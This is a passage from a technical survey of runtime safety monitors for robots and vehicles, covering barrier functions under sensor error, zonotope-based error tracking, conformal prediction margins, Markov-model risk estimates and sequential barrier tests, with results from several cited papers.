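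A robust filter can also steer a machine into a region where no action is robustly safe. In a second example, with an error of up to 0.5 in each of two variables, Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a filter that always chose a robustly safe action when one existed. Runs from several starting points still reached states with no such action, because the filter protected the original safe region but did not ensure that a robustly safe action would remain available.

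The remedy is a second barrier around the states in which pushing in one direction always helps. If that barrier raises the same problem, a third is added, and so on. The machine then always has a safe action, however large the error bound, but must stay in a smaller region. The proof also assumes a single control input of unlimited strength. Real motors and brakes have limits, so a designer would still have to show that the required push is available.

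A car with a lorry close behind it could face the same conflict. The car must brake hard if the obstacle ahead is near, but if the obstacle is further away, hard braking only risks a collision from behind. A larger following distance or a more accurate sensor might remove this conflict, but a better monitor cannot.

### Tracking errors through a calculation

An estimate often combines many readings, and their errors accumulate. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) consider a factory robot that must keep both its *x* and *y* coordinates at or below 4. The robot calculates its position from its measured acceleration, its direction and the time between readings. They write the monitor in RLola, a language in which each line defines a value that the monitor recalculates as readings arrive.

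The simplest way to track the errors is to store a lower and an upper limit for every value, but this loses track of how the values depend on each other. If a value is between 2 and 6, subtracting it from itself should give 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −4 to 4. RLola instead stores the value as 4 + 2*e*, where *e* is an unknown number between −1 and 1, so *e* cancels in the subtraction and the result is 0.

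A calibration offset stays the same throughout a run, so it needs only one unknown. Random noise needs a new unknown for every reading, and each can affect the calculated position from then on. At ten readings a second, that adds 36,000 unknowns an hour, and the monitor eventually runs out of memory or time.

Together, the stored values describe a zonotope. This is the set of points

*c* + *d*₁*g*₁ + … + *d*ₖ*g*ₖ, with every *d*ᵢ between −1 and 1.

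The centre *c* is the best estimate, and each vector *g*ᵢ, called a generator, shows how one unknown error shifts it. In the plane, two non-parallel generators form a parallelogram, and three form a hexagon. If all the generators are parallel, the monitor can replace them with one of the same total length without changing the set. A robot that can turn freely produces generators in many directions, so the monitor has to approximate the set to reduce their number.

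A sound reduction replaces the zonotope with a simpler one that contains all of it. For example, in a zonotope centred at the origin with generators (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), both coordinates range from −3 to 3, so a square with generators (3, 0) and (0, 3) contains it. The square also contains the point (3, −3), which the zonotope excludes because *x* reaches 3 only if the shared third error is at its maximum, and *y* is then at least −1.

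The reduction keeps every possible state, so checking the reduced set misses no violation that checking the full zonotope would find. But the added states can cause false alarms, often with a delay. In this example, the ranges of *x* and *y* are unchanged at first, while the range of *x* − *y* grows from ±4 to ±6. The extra uncertainty carries into any later calculation that combines the two coordinates.

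This guarantee depends on a fraction *p* that the designer sets in RLola. The monitor raises an alarm when more than that fraction of the possible range is over the limit. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that for *p* up to 0.5, a monitor with reduction raises every alarm that one without reduction would raise. However, only *p* = 0 catches every possible violation. For example, if the position is between 3.6 and 4.3 and the limit is 4, a monitor with *p* = 0.5 raises no alarm, because only about 43% of the range is over the limit.

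In simulated runs of this robot, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.5% with the best reduction method to 6.6% with a plain box. Each method took less than 0.1 ms to process a reading.

### Choosing the reduction during the run

The best reduction method depends on the zonotope's current shape. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, September 2026) presents a monitor that switches between four methods. Whenever the zonotope exceeds its size limit, the monitor tries sequences of reductions over the next five readings, which it predicts by extending the recent trend. It compares each outcome with an unreduced zonotope, applies the first step of the best sequence, and repeats the search at the next reading.

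This search takes a lot of computing time, so small neural networks were trained to imitate it. Each network ranks the four methods using 15 properties of the zonotope. In one version, three networks vote, and the monitor runs a short search only if they disagree, which happened in 6% of decisions.

The monitor was tested on a simulated five-joint robot arm with a forbidden area, and its speed was measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer.

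| How the monitor chooses a reduction | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Best single method throughout | 29.68% |
| Worst single method throughout | 62.11% |
| Best method for the current step only | 1.96% |
| Search over five steps with predicted readings | 1.78% |
| One neural network | 5.08% |
| Three networks voting | 1.92% |
| Three networks, with a search if they disagree | 1.79% |

*Medians over 20 simulated runs in Krsmanović and colleagues' tests, with a size limit of 150.*

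Most of the improvement comes from switching between methods, and looking ahead adds little at this size limit. The method the monitor chose in about 85% of cases had a false-alarm rate of 39.7% when used alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest that occasionally using the other methods keeps the zonotope in a form this one can handle.

The networks are outside the trusted base because all four options are sound and a bad choice can only make the zonotope larger than necessary. A learned component can therefore improve a monitor without weakening its guarantee, as long as simple code restricts it to sound options.

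The monitor missed no violations in about 700,000 events. However, Krsmanović and colleagues judged every alarm against the unreduced zonotope, not the arm's true position. If poor sensors make even the unreduced zonotope cross the limit while the arm is safely inside, the alarm counts as correct. The rates in the table therefore include only the false alarms that the reduction adds, and the false-alarm rate in a factory could be higher.

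### Verifying a learned barrier function during the run

Barrier functions for complicated machines are hard to find by hand, so researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. Training does not guarantee that the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. Proving this in advance means covering the whole state space, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹² points in six dimensions.

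*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies the network while the machine runs, and only over the region the machine could soon reach. The monitor uses the current state and the known limits on the controller's commands to calculate a cone containing every possible path over a set period. If the cone does not touch the unsafe states, the monitor does nothing more.

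If it does, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point on the barrier's boundary, where *h* = 0. The networks use ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, so the state space splits into pieces on which the network is a linear function. On each piece, the barrier condition reduces to linear inequalities, which a program can check quickly. The monitor checks the piece that contains the boundary point, then its neighbours, and works outwards along the boundary within the cone. If a check fails, the fallback takes over.

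The machine keeps moving during the check, so timing also matters. Suppose readings arrive every τ seconds and the fallback needs *h*₀ seconds of warning. Each check must cover the next 2τ + *h*₀ seconds and finish within τ. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if a check passes, the barrier condition holds along the machine's path for at least the next *h*₀ seconds. The braking car takes 3.8 s to stop, including the delay, so *h*₀ would have to be at least 3.8 s.

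The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with a six-dimensional state and a control step of 0.1 s. An existing tool verified two small networks in advance, in 50 s and 253 s. It found a fault in the largest network, which has 16 layers of 16 units, after 6 s, but had not finished checking an 8-layer network after two hours. The runtime monitor found violations in both larger networks.

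The monitor raised warnings in more runs when it checked further ahead. With the 16-layer network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 s ahead, in 68 at 12 s and in 181 at 20 s. A warning means that the barrier condition fails somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite was about to become unsafe. The increase therefore shows that the monitor examined more of a faulty network, and some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary.

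Checks took less than 16 ms on average, well within the 100 ms step, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time. A late answer would be most dangerous near the boundary, where Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can take longer because the cone contains more pieces.

The monitor receives the exact state. In principle, it could allow for sensor error by starting the cone from every state within the error bound, since the theorem only requires the cone to contain the true path. This would widen the cone, adding more pieces to check and more false alarms. Developers can also test a learned barrier function statistically on recorded runs, which gives a weaker guarantee but avoids solving inequalities during operation.

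### Where the error bound comes from

For a simple sensor, an engineer can often derive the error bound from known causes. Both zonotope papers use an error model from ISO 5725, an international standard on measurement accuracy, which separates a constant offset from an error that varies between readings. For the joints of the robot arm, Krsmanović and colleagues attribute the offset to calibration, the starting position and imperfections in the sensor's response, and the varying error to rounding and jitter. An engineer can measure each of these on a test bench. If a sensor divides a full turn into 4,096 steps, the rounding error is at most half a step, or 0.044°.

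Random noise may have no maximum. If it follows a bell curve and the designer sets the bound at three standard deviations, about 0.27% of readings fall outside it. At twenty readings a second, that is about 194 readings an hour, half of them wrong in the dangerous direction. A wider bound makes such readings rarer but causes more false alarms.

A learned perception network is harder to bound, because its error depends on what it sees. Dean and colleagues use a simplified model in which the error in a given state is at most

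*Lγ* + σ/√*N*,

where *N* is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state. The first term allows for differences between the state and its neighbours, and the second for noise in the training labels, which averages out over many examples. For illustration, let *Lγ* be 1 m and σ be 5 m. With 25 nearby examples the bound is 2 m, and with 4 it is 3.5 m. A developer can use the formula to decide where to collect more data, especially in states where the barrier condition leaves little room for error.

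When a learned model estimates the state from images, the error bound has a much weaker basis than test-bench measurements. Dean and colleagues derive such a bound for a simple regression method that averages the labels of similar images. The bound holds with high probability for any one fixed image, and they note that extending it to all images at once is not straightforward. It also requires a measure of similarity under which similar images always come from similar states. A photograph of a road could violate this requirement, because a camera pointed at it could record nearly the same image as one pointed at the real road. For neural networks, they note that most analyses give an average error, while a safety proof needs a limit for each input.

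### Bounds against deliberate attacks

An attacker can greatly change a network's output by making small changes to an image. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) protects against this by calculating part of the error bound during the run. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most a known amount, a verification program can calculate upper and lower limits for the network's estimate over all the images the camera might have captured before the attack. GUARDIAN then widens this range by the network's ordinary error bound and chooses an action for the resulting set of states.

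GUARDIAN chooses the action using a precomputed value function, which identifies the states from which the machine can stay safe despite the worst disturbances. If the proposed action could lead out of these states, the filter replaces it with the action that has the best worst-case outcome.

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway 20 m wide, with a network that estimated its position from camera images. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that otherwise steered it off, and each step took 0.032 s of the available 0.1 s. At one point the set of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, and all 100,000 simulated paths that fitted the images remained on the runway.

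The calculated range also varies with the situation. In another test, a vehicle located itself by its distances from four landmarks. When most of the landmarks were roughly in line, the attack caused larger errors in some places, and GUARDIAN was more conservative there. In a one-dimensional comparison, the measurement-robust barrier condition of Dean and colleagues had no solution once the possible measurement error doubled, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

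The proof depends on three conditions. First, the same direction of control must be safe in every state the system might be in, which is the problem that Nanayakkara and colleagues address. Second, the attack must stay within the assumed strength, which was about 2% of the pixel range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A sticker on a sign or low sun in the camera would change some pixels by far more. Third, the network's ordinary error bound must hold. GUARDIAN calculates how much an attack can shift the estimate, but it assumes a bound on how far the estimate is from the truth without an attack.

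Size is another limitation. The taxiing images had only 8 × 16 pixels, and the time for the advance computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### When the error exceeds the bound

None of these theorems applies once the true state is outside the assumed range, and the physical result can then be anything from harmless to severe. Suppose the car that must keep 5 m from an obstacle allows for an error of 2 m, but its estimate is 3 m too long. It slows down as before and comes no closer than 4 m. The braking car has no such margin. With the same error and a reading of 45.3 m, it has 42.3 m left, 1 m less than it needs to stop, and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. If a perception program misses a parked car and reports an object 20 m beyond it, even the first car hits the parked car, at 6.5 m/s.

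Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, proposed barrier functions that a designer can build without knowing the size of the error. According to Rober and colleagues, such a filter may protect only an enlarged version of the safe region when errors are large, just as the 5 m gap shrank to 4 m. The designer still needs a bound on the error to know how large that region is.

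Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensor error never exceeds its bound, and suggest combining several sensors to detect and correct faults. The software that does this becomes part of the trusted base. Their running range can also reveal some faults by itself, but it may do so late. Suppose the car starts 100 m from a stationary obstacle and the sensor's error grows by 0.1 m with each reading. The error passes the 2 m bound at the 21st step, but the readings contradict the model only at the 41st. During the second between these steps, the monitor's checks still pass although its guarantee no longer holds.

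A constant error of 3 m is a shared bias (the case δ = 0 of the observation inequality), so it would never cause a contradiction. To find such an error, engineers need an independent measurement, such as one taken against a landmark at a known distance.

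## Statistical guarantees from recorded runs

When no hard error bound is available, recorded runs can still show how far the monitor's predictions were from what happened. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, these errors support a statement such as "in at most 5% of runs, the prediction is too optimistic by more than 3 m".

### Scoring a run

These methods need a number that measures how close each run came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides this number. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, in the form *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. Larger formulas combine these statements using "and", "or" and "not", and time operators such as "always during the next 5 s" and "at some moment during the next 5 s".

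Suppose the braking car's learned controller normally slows down by itself, and the rule is to stay at least 2 m from the obstacle for the next 5 s. With *d* for the distance and G for "always", the formula is

G₍₀,₅₎ (*d* − 2 ≥ 0).

The robustness score ρ measures how well a run satisfies the formula. For a basic statement, it is the value of *h*, here *d* − 2. For "always", it is the lowest value in the period, and for "at some moment", the highest. For "and", it is the lower of the two scores, and for "or", the higher. "Not" reverses the sign. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

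If the car starts 60 m away at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 5 s, 10 m from the obstacle, and the score is 8 m. If it hits the obstacle, the distance falls to 0 and the score is −2 m.

The score depends on units when a formula mixes quantities. If the rule also sets a speed limit near the obstacle, evaluating "and" requires comparing metres with metres per second, so the designer has to decide how many metres count as equal to one metre per second.

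### A margin from 99 past errors

The score of a run in progress depends on its future, so a monitor has to predict it. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use past prediction errors to decide how much to trust the prediction. Their direct method has four steps:

1. Train a program on recorded runs to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
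2. Take 99 other recorded runs, the calibration runs. At the same moment in each, predict the score, and subtract the score the run actually achieved. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the margin *C*.
4. In a new run, let the car continue if the predicted score is above *C*, and raise an alarm otherwise.

Suppose the 95th smallest error is 3 m. A predicted score of 8 m passes, because the actual score is probably at least 5 m. A predicted score of 2 m raises an alarm, even though a score of 2 m would mean that the car obeys the rule.

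The 95% comes from a counting argument. If the new run and the 99 calibration runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking 95th or lower, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. In general, for *k* calibration runs and an allowed failure rate δ, the margin is the calibration error with rank (*k* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

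This technique, called conformal prediction, requires no assumptions about the predictor or the distribution of its errors. A poor predictor produces a larger margin and more false alarms, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

The number of calibration runs limits how small a failure rate the method can guarantee. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs, and 0.1% requires at least 999. For one failure in a billion, a developer would need almost a billion runs, so the method does not remove the testing problem for very rare failures.

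### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the monitor lets continue and that then break the rule. A 5% limit allows up to 50 of these missed violations in 1,000 runs, on average. If the monitor lets 900 runs continue, 50 violations would be about one in eighteen of them, but if it lets only 100 continue, 50 would be half.

Lindemann and colleagues' theorem gives a 95% probability of obeying the rule "if" the predicted score is above the margin. They note that their probabilities are unconditional, so the 95% is not the success rate among runs whose predicted score is above the margin.

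The guarantee also does not limit false alarms or establish what share of dangerous runs the monitor catches. If only 3% of runs break the rule, a monitor that never raises an alarm already keeps missed violations below 5% of all runs.

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal, because it averages over everything that varies between runs. A conditional guarantee would hold for a particular situation. If 10% of the runs are on wet roads, the margin could fail in half of the wet runs and none of the dry ones, and the average failure rate would still be 5%.

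The 95% guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over new runs. With 99 calibration runs, a developer who happens to record unusually easy ones gets a margin that is too small. If errors vary continuously, about one in forty such sets gives a margin that holds in less than 90% of new runs. With 5,680 calibration runs, the share of new runs in which the margin holds is typically within a few tenths of a percentage point of 95%.

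Each margin also applies to only one moment in a run. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 100 predictions in 5 s, and their failure probabilities can add up, as with repeated proposals. Keeping the total at or below 5% in the worst case means allowing 0.05% per check, which takes at least 1,999 calibration runs.

### The original experiments

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 during its ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The monitor had to predict whether the altitude would stay above 750 m for the next 2 s. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The prediction error stayed within the margin in 96 of the 100 test runs, and the monitor missed no violations.

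They then tested two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs for each. One rule limited how far the car could be from the centre of the lane, and the other required it to return towards the centre soon after drifting away. Across the four combinations of controller and rule, errors stayed within the margin in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, and the monitor missed zero to two violations.

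The F-16 tests also included an indirect method, which calculates a margin for the aircraft's predicted altitude at each future time step and then finds the worst score within those margins. This shows which part of a rule is at risk and when, but it splits the 5% over all 200 time steps, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The 200 runs from CARLA were far too few, so Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method there. Even with enough data, the indirect method was more conservative than the direct one.

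### From readings to the true state

In these experiments, the monitor knew the past states exactly. The counting argument also applies to a predictor that uses sensor readings, as long as the calibration runs include the true outcome. Each error is the score predicted from the readings minus the score calculated from the true state. The developer therefore needs an independent way to obtain the true state during calibration, such as a simulator or a much more accurate instrument.

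*Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a simulated factory where people walk near robot arms. A radio system locates tags the workers wear, and a camera system estimates the same positions. The monitor checks whether the two estimates have agreed to within 5 cm for the last half second. If they disagree, it assumes the worker has been moving as fast as possible since the last agreement.

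Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded from 1,000 calibration samples, with 95% probability, that when the sensors agree, their estimates are within 0.8 m of the true position. This links sensor agreement, which the monitor can observe, to the unobservable true error. But any sample in which the sensors disagree satisfies the statement automatically, so if the sensors rarely agree, these samples could account for most of the 95%.

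The result also depends on the simulator's error model, which adds Gaussian noise to the radio positions. In a real factory, both systems could agree and be wrong if they used the same incorrect floor plan.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) replaces this assumption with a limit ε on how much the two distributions can differ.

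The calculation is simplest when ε limits the total variation distance, the same measure as in the observation inequality. An event with 3% probability in calibration then has at most 3% + ε probability in use. To keep failures below 5% with ε = 2%, the designer chooses a margin that fails at most 3% of the time in calibration. With 99 runs, that margin is the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. With ε = 4%, the margin is the largest error. Once ε reaches 5%, no finite margin is enough, and the monitor has to raise an alarm every time.

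Small physical changes can use up this allowance. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, increasing the standard deviation of the noise in a simulated F-16's altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet gave an estimated total variation distance of 0.142 between the prediction errors before and after the change. In another, a robot arm had to pick up a box whose range of starting positions had moved by 1 cm in two directions, and the estimated distance was 0.051 for the direct method. Both tests allowed a failure rate of 20%, and neither would have had a finite margin at 5%.

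With the 20% allowance, the direct method reached its target in the F-16 test, while the version without a correction for the shift did not. The arm test left out runs in which the robot failed to place the box, so its guarantee does not cover those failures.

Zhao and colleagues estimated ε using runs from the new conditions. A developer with enough such runs could calibrate on them instead. Without them, ε is an assumption, and Zhao and colleagues suggest treating it as a setting for how cautious the monitor is.

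*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of machines, with a logic that can also express rules about which machines can communicate. In one of the paper's simulated shifts, a change to the controller lowers a drone swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9. The guarantee still requires a limit on the total difference between the two distributions.

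Weighting the calibration runs can be less wasteful when the developer knows what has changed. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs were on wet roads, but 30% of runs in use will be. Each wet run then gets a weight of 3 and each dry run a weight of 7/9. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights from the calibration runs and a small set of runs from the new conditions. The paper uses them to learn rules that describe a system's behaviour, but the weighting works the same way for a runtime monitor. It corrects for wet roads becoming more common, but not for any change in how the car behaves on them.

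### Inferring risk from a Markov model

A conformal margin averages over situations. A monitor with a probability model can instead estimate the risk given the readings in the current run.

Suppose the obstacle is a stopped vehicle that may be about to reverse. Before any reading, the probability that it will reverse is 10%. A camera program reports reversing lights in 90% of cases when the vehicle is about to reverse and in 5% when it is not. If the program reports lights, the probability rises to

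0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3.

If a reversing vehicle leads to a collision within the next few seconds 30% of the time, and a stationary one never does, the risk is now 20%. The monitor raises an alarm if the risk is above a chosen threshold.

A monitor can repeat this calculation over time using a hidden Markov model, which specifies the possible states, the probability of moving from one to another, and the probability of each reading in each state. After every reading, the monitor updates the probability of each state and calculates the average risk over a fixed number of future steps. In 2021, Junges, Torfah and Seshia developed a method that makes such monitoring efficient even when the model doesn't assign probabilities to some choices.

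The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk given by any model within those ranges. In the example, if the initial probability of reversing is between 5% and 20%, the risk is between about 15% and 25%, and the monitor reports 25%.

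Skurka and colleagues compare each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true model and the same readings. They prove that if the true probabilities are within the learned ranges, their monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. This guarantee applies to the readings in the run being monitored, but it covers only the risk estimate. Even the ideal monitor will pass some runs that end in a violation, because the readings give only partial information.

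The ranges are wide at first and shrink as more simulated runs become available. With unlimited data, they converge to the true values if the developer has listed the right states and possible transitions. This result gives no probability that the ranges contain the true values after a given number of runs. To use the data well, the method looks for sequences of readings where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart and simulates more runs like those.

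Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on models of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, two robots that must avoid each other, and a board game. In a two-robot model with 1,001 states, the monitor that used single learned probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences of sensor readings, usually slightly, while the monitor that used probability ranges overestimated the risk for almost all of them. In a model built to contain very rare situations, the single-value monitor sometimes reported a low risk when the true risk was high.

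Across most models, the monitor with ranges missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor, with few extra false alarms. In the exception, a version of the board game where the learner lacked some relevant variables, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Two methods that learn directly from data without a state model were less accurate.

| Monitor | Training time | Time per estimate |
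|---|---|---|
| Markov model with ranges | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Markov model with single values | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction with a neural network | 345 s (on a GPU) | 1.6 ms |

*Times in Skurka and colleagues' tests on a two-robot model with 2,161 states.*

An estimate that takes 20 ms would fit within the braking car's 50 ms cycle. But for the two most detailed runway models, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, no method came close to the ideal monitor, and learning on the larger one exceeded a 12-hour limit. A model that included many road users would need far more states.

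### Testing a barrier function while the machine runs

Statistical tests can also check, during a run, whether the machine still behaves as its safety argument assumes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for learned barrier functions in systems with random disturbances.

The barrier functions here are high where the machine is in danger. A valid barrier function *B* is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next while the machine is inside. The probability that the machine ever leaves the safe region is then at most the starting value of *B*. If *B* starts at 0.1, this probability is at most 10%.

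A barrier function *B* trained on examples may violate the condition on its average change, and a valid one may become invalid when the machine or its surroundings change. The monitor tests the hypothesis that, at every step, the expected next value of *B*, given the run so far, is no higher than its current value.

The test works like a bet against this hypothesis. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ ≥ 0 using only what it has already observed. If *B* then changes by Δ, the betting factor is

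*E* = 1 + λΔ.

The factor is above 1 when *B* rises and below 1 when *B* falls. Because *B* cannot fall below zero, limiting the stake λ to 1/*B* keeps the factor from becoming negative. If the hypothesis is true, the change Δ in *B* is zero or negative on average, so the expected factor is at most 1 whatever stake the monitor chooses.

The monitor multiplies the factors to get *M*, which is like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 and always bets on a rise. If the barrier function is valid, the expected value of *M* never exceeds 1. The monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

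If the barrier function is valid, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the gambler's winnings ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the winnings reach 20. The expected winnings are still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would make the expected winnings greater than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is a contradiction.

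The monitor can therefore check *M* after every step without increasing the 5%, whereas a conformal monitor needs an allowance for each check. The guarantee also holds from every starting state, so easy runs cannot compensate for difficult ones.

### Choosing the stake

The simplest choice is always to bet the maximum, λ = 1/*B*. Then *M* is *B* divided by its starting value, and the alarm sounds when *B* has grown twentyfold. If *B* repeatedly climbs from 0.02 to 0.03 over several steps and then falls back, *M* loses in each fall what it gained in the climb. A gambler who could bet only during the climbs would multiply *M* by 1.5 each time and pass 20 after eight climbs.

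Cao and colleagues' adaptive rule bets more when *B* has recently been rising steadily and bets nothing when its recent changes add up to a fall. With a valid barrier function, no such rule can make money on average, because past changes do not reveal when *B* is about to rise on average.

Even a perfect betting rule cannot detect every exit from the safe region. If *B* rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 as the machine leaves, the largest possible product is 1/0.1 = 10, below the threshold of 20. The rule misses this violation because the barrier function allowed a 10% risk of leaving, so one exit is not strong evidence against it at the 5% level.

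Cao and colleagues also allow the threshold to change during a run of known length. It can start high and fall to 1/α, which avoids alarms from brief disturbances at the start and keeps the false-alarm limit at α. It can also start low and rise to 1/α, which catches some failures earlier but raises the limit above α.

### Results on valid and invalid barrier functions

The tests with known equations used 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. Two systems had barrier functions that were proven valid. In a third test, extra random forces acted on the second system from step 100 onwards, which made its barrier function invalid. The last system used a neural network as its barrier function. This function was invalid from the start because, at one point, its value was at most 0.127 but its expected next value was at least 0.132.

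| Test | Highest alarm rate from any starting state, maximum → adaptive stake | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5%, maximum → adaptive stake |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, valid | 4.8% → 0.9% | 0% → 0% |
| System 2, valid | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| System 2 with extra forces, invalid | 100% → 92.0% | 18.1% → 82.1% |
| System 3, invalid | 69.4% → 96.3% | 24.0% → 79.0% |

*Results of Cao and colleagues with a constant threshold of 20.*

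Both rules kept the alarm rate below 5% for the valid functions. The adaptive rule detected the invalid ones from many more starting states.

An alarm means that the barrier condition has probably failed, not necessarily that the system is in danger. With a threshold that started high, about 47% of the runs with extra forces raised an alarm, but none left the safe region. Cao and colleagues do not count these as false alarms because the barrier function was invalid, but an operator whose machine stopped in almost half of its safe runs would. For System 3, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe region from 42.9% to 22.7%.

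### A robot policy with injected faults

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. In simulation, the model controlled a robot arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Each of the six kinds of fault rotated the arm's movement commands, pushed its hand with a constant force, or rotated the commands and ignored small ones. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

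| 180 runs with faults | Left the workspace | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 |
| Stop at the alarm | 19 | 10 |
| Policy corrected using recorded runs | 1 | 101 |

*Counts from Cao and colleagues' robot test.*

The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults, but a sample this small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Most of the remaining exits happened within about 2 s, before enough evidence had built up. Evaluating the barrier function and updating the test took an average of 0.43 ms per step, less than 1% of the 50 ms control cycle.

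This test used a threshold that started low, because a missed exit can have serious consequences on a robot. The nominal α was 10%, but the paper's theorem gives a limit of about 27% for this threshold. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, 40 runs left the workspace instead of 19. Both limits apply only if the barrier function is valid for the robot without faults. Cao and colleagues trained one function per task on 20 runs without faults and did not prove that these functions were valid.

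The barrier function also received 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of the objects. A real robot would have to estimate these coordinates, and sensor noise could make *B* appear to rise or fall when its true value had not. The proof covers the estimated values only if they satisfy the barrier condition themselves. Cao and colleagues list systems with incomplete observations as future work.

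### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What has a limit | Average or this run | Readings or true state | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal margin | Missed violations as a share of all runs | Average over new runs and calibration sets | True state, if calibration runs include it | New runs follow the calibration distribution |
| Conformal margin with a shift limit | The same | The same | The same | The distribution has changed by at most ε |
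| Markov model with ranges | Underestimation of the risk | This run's readings | Risk to the true state, estimated from readings | Right list of states, and true probabilities within the ranges |
| Sequential barrier test | Alarms while the barrier function is valid | Each run, from its own starting state | Exact state in the tests | Barrier function and controller stay fixed during the run |

A developer can combine these methods, but one method's percentage guarantee does not carry over to another. For example, a 5% limit on alarms in the barrier test does not limit missed violations. Cao and colleagues' limit also applies to each run separately, so over 100 runs a valid barrier function could cause up to five alarms on average. To keep the probability of any such alarm below 5% across all 100 runs, the developer can set α to 0.05% for each run, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000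 and delays detection.

### Changed controllers and the monitor's own interventions

Calibration runs record the behavior of one controller. Suppose the old controller started braking 60 m from an obstacle, and a retrained one starts at 50 m. A predictor trained on the old runs may overestimate the final gap by up to 10 m, but the margin from those runs is still 3 m, so the monitor could miss violations far more than 5% of the time. Monitors whose proofs cover every possible command do not have this problem.

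The monitor also changes the runs by intervening. Suppose the calibration runs come from a car without a monitor, and the car never stopped 40 m from an obstacle. With the monitor, it sometimes stops there and then starts again. The calibration data include no measurements of prediction error for a car stopped at that distance.

A monitor that ends the run at its first alarm largely avoids this problem. Until then, the car behaves exactly as it would without the monitor, so the calibration data still apply to each check. The designer only has to divide the allowed failure rate among the checks. The problem is more serious for a monitor that hands control back and lets the run continue.

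If interventions are rare, the method of Zhao and colleagues can account for them. With the same starting conditions and disturbances, the monitored and unmonitored cars behave identically until the first intervention, so the total variation distance between their runs is at most the probability of an intervention. If the monitor intervenes in 2% of runs, the designer can set ε to 2% and use the 97th smallest of 99 errors as the margin instead of the 95th. But the larger margin causes more interventions, so the designer must check that the rate stays at or below 2%. If the monitor intervenes in 5% of runs or more, this argument gives no finite margin for a 5% failure rate.

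Weighting the recorded runs does not help with situations that the calibration data lack. The developer can instead record new runs with the monitor switched on. These include the restarts, but not what would have happened if the monitor had not blocked an action, so an alarm followed by a safe stop could have been a false alarm or a prevented crash.

A monitor can also keep adjusting the margin during use. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, makes predictions more cautious after each error and less cautious after each success. It can follow gradual changes, but Cao and colleagues point out that such methods offer only average or long-run guarantees. The monitor also has to check whether each prediction was right, which it cannot do for the actions it blocked.

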